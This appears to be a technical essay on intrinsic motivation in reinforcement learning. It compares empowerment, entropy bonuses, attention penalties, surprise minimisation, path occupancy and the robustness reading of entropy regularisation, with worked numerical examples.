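The first part is the entropy of the policy, which an entropy bonus rewards. The second is an observer's remaining uncertainty about the action after seeing where it led. The bonus therefore equals the mutual information only if every outcome reveals the action that caused it. The hall with four exits satisfies this condition, and the table compares it with some variants.

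| What the four moves do, and how the agent picks them | Action entropy | Mutual information | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different exits, equal probabilities | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Two moves share an exit, equal probabilities | 1.386 | 1.040 | 1.099 |
| A random exit whatever the move, equal probabilities | 1.386 | 0 | 0 |
| Four different exits, always the same move | 0 | 0 | 1.386 |

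In the second row, the agent leaves by the shared exit half the time, and an observer then can't tell which of two moves it made. The average uncertainty about the move is therefore 0.347, half of ln 2. Empowerment is higher than the mutual information in this row because it uses the move probabilities that maximise mutual information. Mohamed and Rezende find these probabilities by training a model to guess the move from the outcome, then weighting each move by the exponential of the average log probability that the model gives it. The two moves with their own exits get a weight of 1 and the other two get 0.5 each. The weights add up to 3, so an agent using these probabilities takes each exit a third of the time, and its empowerment is ln 3.

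Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls the mutual information under the agent's actual policy "on-policy empowerment". Empowerment itself is a property of the state, so the agent in the last row, which never uses three of its exits, is as empowered as the agent in the first. An agent rewarded for on-policy empowerment would have to vary its moves to earn any reward.

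Belikov derives such a reward:

r = ln q(a | s, s′) − ln π(a | s)

where q is a learned model that guesses the action from the states before and after it. The second term is the ordinary entropy bonus, and the first is a deduction for actions that the model can't identify. If the exits are random, the deduction cancels the bonus. This suggests a simple test. Suppose the pantry had eight buttons that did nothing. An agent that wanted only action entropy would score ln 8, or 2.08, in the pantry and 1.386 in the hall, so it would prefer the pantry. An agent that wanted empowerment would prefer the hall.

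Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built empowerment into a method that learns a reward from an expert's demonstrations. They use empowerment as the potential in a shaping reward, which alone couldn't change the best policy. They also penalise the policy for departing from the weighting above, and this penalty can change the best policy. They report that the learned rewards transferred better than those of earlier methods to a robot with disabled legs and to a maze with its passage moved. At imitating the expert, though, their method did about as well as an earlier one that already had an entropy bonus, when the earlier method's reward could also depend on actions.

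### Paying for attention

Models of limited attention, which economists call rational inattention, also use mutual information, but between the action and the state in which the agent takes it. The agent maximises

E[ r(s, a) ] − τ I(S; A)

so it pays for letting its actions depend on what it sees. Belikov's example of the difference is an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. If it visits both rooms equally often, its action reveals the room, and I(S; A) is 0.69. Within each room its action is fixed, so I(A; S′ | s) is zero. For an agent that turns at random in both rooms, with each turn leading somewhere different, the two values are reversed.

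An attention penalty and an empowerment reward therefore both favour the agent that turns at random, although one subtracts mutual information and the other adds it. Written as entropies, both contain the entropy bonus:

−I(S; A) = H(A | s) − H(A)

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

An entropy bonus adds H(A|S), the entropy of the agent's actions given the state, to the objective. A penalty on the mutual information between states and actions adds the same term but also subtracts H(A), the entropy of the actions across all states. An agent with limited attention therefore avoids this penalty equally well by always turning left or by turning at random.

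The best policy under the attention penalty looks familiar:

π(a | s) ∝ p(a) · exp( r(s, a)/τ )

This is the choice rule from control as inference, except that p(a) is how often the agent itself takes the action overall, so the prior is no longer a free choice. Suppose labels show which door leads to the pantry, somebody swaps the rooms between visits, the bread in the pantry is worth 1, and τ = 1. If the pantry is on each side half the time, the agent picks the correct door 73% of the time. If the pantry is on the left 80% of the time, the agent ignores the labels and always goes left. This earns 0.8 with no information penalty. Following the labels every time would earn 1 minus a penalty of 0.50, and using them only partly does no better than 0.8. An agent that follows control as inference with an even prior would still pick the correct door 73% of the time, whichever side the pantry is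 on. An experimenter can therefore tell the two rules apart by changing how often the pantry is on each side.

### Seeking surprise and avoiding it

A change of sign has a much larger effect when the variables stay the same. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to minimise surprise. The reward for reaching a state is

r(s) = ln p(s)

where p is a distribution that the agent fits to the states it has visited so far in the episode. Suppose an agent has spent nine of the last ten minutes in the pantry and one in the hall. The pantry then earns −0.11 and the hall −2.30, so the agent prefers the pantry. If we reverse the sign, it prefers the hall by the same margin.

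In Tetris, this agent learned to play almost perfectly without being told the score. New pieces keep arriving and soon form many different messy boards unless the player clears rows, so clearing rows keeps the board familiar. Two novelty-seeking agents instead created more and more distinct patterns of blocks, and their scores fell as they trained. In a simulation of a two-legged robot on a pedestal, the surprise-minimising agent learned to keep its balance against random shoves and flying objects, while the novelty-seeking agents jumped off the pedestal.

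Berseth and colleagues did not sample games neutrally, but chose environments where disruptive things happen by themselves. They confirmed this by comparing each agent's state entropy with that of an agent that acts at random. In Tetris, a novelty-seeking agent's entropy was only 1.5 above the random agent's, and the surprise-minimising agent's was 11.9 below it. In the Atari game Berzerk, the differences were 17.2 above and 2.9 below. Random play in Berzerk is already fairly predictable, so an agent that avoids surprise can reduce it only a little. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason. This is the dark-room problem again, but here experimenters can measure in advance whether the environment has a dark room.

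The experimenters also left themselves less freedom than the defenders of active inference in that dispute, because the agent's expectations came from its own recent states and nobody could adjust them afterwards to fit its behaviour. They still chose how to describe the states, which they say strongly influences what the agent does, and they could fill the agent's memory in advance. When they put a checkerboard pattern there, the agent tried to build a checkerboard in Tetris, so the pattern worked as a preference prior.

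The two signs can work together in one agent. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the surprise-minimising agent didn't explore enough to find the safe room without help. When it was also given a bonus for reaching states it had seldom visited, it found the room, and then accepted more surprise early in each episode in exchange for less later. The two rewards don't cancel, because novelty is measured against everything the agent has seen in training, and surprise against the current episode.

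### Living in order to keep moving

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose nearly the opposite goal. Their agents have no reward for food or points and maximise

V = E[ Σ γᵗ { H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) } ]

The first term is the entropy of the agent's own choices, and the second is the entropy of what happens next, weighted by β. Most of the experiments set β to zero. A dead agent has only one action, "stay", so it receives no further reward. A living agent with nine moves can receive up to ln 9, or 2.20, per step, so it has a reason to eat and stay alive.

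In one experiment, the occupancy agent was a mouse in a grid world with a cat, an obstacle, a corner with food and a home that the cat couldn't enter. A rival agent received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive, and made occasional random moves at a rate set so that the two agents' lifespans matched. Both learned to lure the cat around the obstacle and then grab the food. The rival ran clockwise about 90% of the time, while the occupancy agent ran in each direction about equally often. In another experiment, the agents had to keep a pole on a moving cart from tipping more than 36 degrees. The rival held the pole nearly upright, while the occupancy agent swung it from side to side.

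Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues present this as behaviour without reward maximisation. But if a state offers n(s) moves, then

H(A | s) = ln n(s) − D( π ‖ uniform )

With β = 0, the occupancy agent therefore acts exactly like an agent that gets a reward of ln n(s) in each state and incurs a KL penalty for departing from random choice. In open space, that reward is 2.20 per step for staying alive. The rival was also rewarded for staying alive, but it had no KL penalty, and its random moves took no account of danger. The experiments show that an entropy bonus produces more varied behaviour than occasional random moves at the same lifespan, but not that the variety comes from abandoning reward. A fairer rival would have had the same reward for living and an entropy bonus, and by the identity it would also have run both ways round.

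Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that the agent's behaviour depends heavily on ln n(s). If we remove this term and keep only the KL penalty, an agent that moves at random gets the highest possible score, zero, and has no reason to avoid the cat. In most uses of control as inference, an entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty towards a uniform prior only by a constant that doesn't affect behaviour, but here the difference varies with the state and is the agent's only reason to stay alive.

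The weight on the second entropy, β, also matters. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one room of a four-room world noisy, so that each move there led to a random neighbouring square. Agents with a positive β were drawn to this room, but less so if they planned far ahead, because they couldn't reliably reach food there. In another world, the agent could open a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With β = 0 it left the fence open about half the time, and with β = 1 nearly all the time, since a free pet makes the future less predictable. They call this a basic form of altruism, but an agent with the same objective would also release a harmful animal if that made the future less predictable.

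### One principle for every motive

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that empowerment, active inference and path occupancy all describe agents that keep their options as varied as they can, subject to a constraint. Empowered agents have to keep control of the results, active inference agents have to stay close to their preferred observations, and occupancy agents have to stay alive.

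Without limits on the constraint, this description fits any policy. The proof uses Gibbs' inequality, which follows from the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. For any distribution p,

H(π) ≤ −Σ π(a) ln p(a)

with equality only when p = π. Take any policy π₀ that gives every action some probability, and require that the average of −ln π₀(a) be no higher than H(π₀). By Gibbs' inequality, no policy that meets this requirement has a higher entropy than π₀, so π₀ is a constrained entropy maximiser. The theories can disagree about behaviour only through their constraints, and those are exactly what the common description leaves open.

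One of Kiefer's links between the theories also contains a mistake. Kiefer writes the mutual information between a plan and its outcome as H(π) − H(o | π), the entropy of plans minus the entropy of outcomes given the plan, but the first term should be the entropy of outcomes, H(o). For the four useless moves in the pantry, Kiefer's formula gives 1.386, while the mutual information is zero. Kiefer's formula matches the occupancy objective with β = −1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also mention negative β, but as an approximation to empowerment.

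Kiefer's argument about death is more convincing. In a physically realistic model, a dying agent dissolves into its surroundings, so its entropy rises. Suppose β = 1, and the remains of a dead agent drift at random among 100 states. The agent then receives ln 100, or 4.61, per step when dead, but at most ln 9, or 2.20, when alive with nine moves and predictable results, so it should die as soon as it can. It avoids death only because the designer gave a dead agent one action and one state, a choice that acts as a preference prior.

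Kiefer also objected that the agents in the occupancy experiments could see everything, which left the active inference agents nothing to find out, and that the active inference agents chose deterministically, although a full treatment of active inference also maximises the entropy of plans. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, who is one of the creators of the occupancy principle, changed both features in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026). Their agents lived on a 5-by-5 grid with food sources in opposite corners, and could tell whether a source held food only by standing on it. The active inference agent disfavoured starvation but was otherwise indifferent between positions and energy levels, and its precision parameter set how randomly it acted.

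When the precision rose from 0.5 to 10, the active inference agent lived longer, but the entropy of its positions fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats as it settled beside one food source. Agents with similar action entropy can also explore by different amounts. At a precision of 0.8, the active inference agent lived about as long as the occupancy agent and chose its moves about as randomly, but it travelled between the sources 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the occupancy agent.

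The difference depends partly on how the experimenters modelled the sensors. Away from the food, both of the agent's food sensors give random readings. Standing on a source makes one of them reliable, which reduces the ambiguity in expected free energy by 0.69 at every step. If the sensors went blank instead of giving random readings, the agent would have the same information, but the ambiguity would be zero everywhere and this reason to stay by the food would disappear. An empowerment agent in the same experiment also stayed near one source. Its horizon was only five moves, and the sources were eight moves apart. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote judged that a ten-move horizon would take too much computation.

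### Insurance against a wrong reward

Gibbs' inequality also leads to a different reading of the entropy bonus. Since H(π) is the smallest value that −Σ π(a) ln p(a) can take, we can add the expected reward to both and get

E[ r(a) ] + H(π) = min over p of E[ r(a) − ln p(a) ]

We can treat r(a) − ln p(a) as an altered reward, after subtracting a constant so that a uniform p changes nothing. An adversary who knows the agent's policy π chooses the distribution p to minimise the agent's expected altered reward. The best choice is p = π, which lowers the reward most for the actions the agent uses most. Because p must sum to 1, the adversary can lower the reward for one action only by raising it for another.

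At the two labelled doors, with bread worth 1 and the hall worth 0, the constant is ln 2.

| Policy | Expected reward if nothing changes | Expected reward under the worst change |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0.31 |
| Left 73% of the time | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The 73% policy gets 0.27 less reward than the maximum in the original task, but it has the best worst-case guarantee. The worst change for this policy lowers the reward for the bread and raises the reward for the hall until both are 0.62, so the agent gets 0.62 whichever door it opens.

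The result extends beyond one-step tasks and entropy. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) proves that, when the transitions are known, penalising a policy in an MDP solves the same problem as preparing for uncertain rewards. Each penalty corresponds to its own set of possible rewards. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) likewise interprets the penalty as an adversary that changes the rewards.

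For the KL penalty in language model fine-tuning, the adversary changes the reward for a reply y by −τ ln( p(y) / π_ref(y) ). In the lunch example with τ = 1, the worst change against the fine-tuned model lowers the reward for curry by 0.97 and raises those for soup and toast by 0.03 and 1.03, which makes every reply worth 1.03. The adversary can lower the reward for a reply by at most −ln π_ref(y), which is 1.6 for curry but 6.9 for a reply with a reference probability of 0.001. The penalty therefore protects more against a reward model that overrates rare replies than against one that overrates common ones.

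Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, extend the argument to changes in how the world responds to actions. This result is weaker. It provides only a lower bound on the reward under the worst change, and the agent has to train on a different, pessimistic reward:

(1/T) ln r(s, a) + H(S′ | s, a)

T is the number of steps, and r must be positive. The logarithm makes the agent cautious, and the entropy term favours places where the world is already unpredictable, which are harder for an adversary to exploit. Computing the entropy term usually requires a good model of the world. The theorem gives no guarantee about the ordinary reward for an agent that trains on it.

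In experiments with ordinary rewards, agents trained with an entropy bonus still coped with some changes. Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robots to push a puck to a goal, then put a barrier in the way. A standard agent had learned one route and almost always hit the barrier. An agent with an entropy bonus had learned many routes, and some of them went round it. Eysenbach and Levine also searched for the worst place to move the hole in a peg-insertion task. Both agents nearly always succeeded when the hole moved slightly. Only the agent with the bonus succeeded when it moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither succeeded beyond that.

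A curiosity reading doesn't predict these results. If agents vary their actions in order to learn, they should stop when they have nothing left to learn. The robots had finished training before the barrier appeared, but they still varied their actions, and this helped them. The robustness reading also predicts that a larger bonus protects against larger changes. Eysenbach and Levine knocked a puck aside in the middle of an episode and compared agents trained with different bonuses. The agents did equally well without the disturbance, but only the one with the largest bonus coped with big displacements.

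Adding random noise to a standard agent's moves does not adequately replace the bonus. In a navigation task, noise that got the standard agent past a new obstacle also made it stray into areas with heavy penalties. The agent with the bonus moved predictably near those areas and varied its path where that was safe.

One of their tests is less informative. They evaluated agents on the worst-case reward r − ln π, and only the agent with the entropy bonus did well. The average of that quantity is reward plus entropy, which this agent was trained to maximise.

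### Empowerment in human play

People may also seek empowerment. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* describes work by Brändle and colleagues on an alchemy game, in which adults tended to create elements that increased the number of reactions available. Melnikoff and colleagues also found that adults maximised empowerment, and linked it to flow, a feeling of effortless mastery. Yiu and colleagues found that children and adults used empowerment as a clue to what causes what.

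The alchemy result fits several of the readings. An element with many reactions gives a player more actions, more results to control and, if the player hasn't tried them all, more to learn. Such an element also helps a player who wants to make as many elements as possible, since each untried reaction might produce a new one.

An experimenter could separate these motives by letting players try every reaction first, so that nothing remains to learn. The players would then choose between an element with ten reactions that all produce steam and an element with three reactions that produce glass, brick and rust. A player who values action entropy should take the first element, which scores ln 10 against ln 3. A player who values empowerment should take the second, because the first scores zero. A curious player should have no preference. The experimenter could then warn the players that some reactions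 will stop working and that they will need steam later, which would give even a player who doesn't care about variety a reason to take the first element.
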